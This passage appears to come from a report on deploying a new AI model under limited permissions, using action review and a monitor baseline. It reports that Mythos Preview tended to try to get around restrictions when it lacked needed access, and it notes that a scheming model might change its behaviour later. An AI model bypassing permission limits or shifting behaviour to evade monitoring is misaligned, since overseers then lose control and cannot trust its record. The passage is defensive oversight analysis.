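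Tight limits slow the work down, and the behavior of Mythos Preview suggests that a model without the access its task requires is more likely to try to get around the restriction. That would add alerts when the team already has too many. The company should therefore start the new model on tasks it can finish with the permissions it has, and tell it to stop and ask when it can't finish one.

It can restore permissions one at a time as evidence accumulates. If reviewers check 3,000 of the new model's actions and find no misuse, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, provided the model keeps behaving the same way. A scheming model might change its behavior later, so a clean record is better evidence against carelessness than against hidden goals. But the monitor can use those 3,000 actions as a baseline of the model's ordinary work, which makes such a change easier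 to notice.
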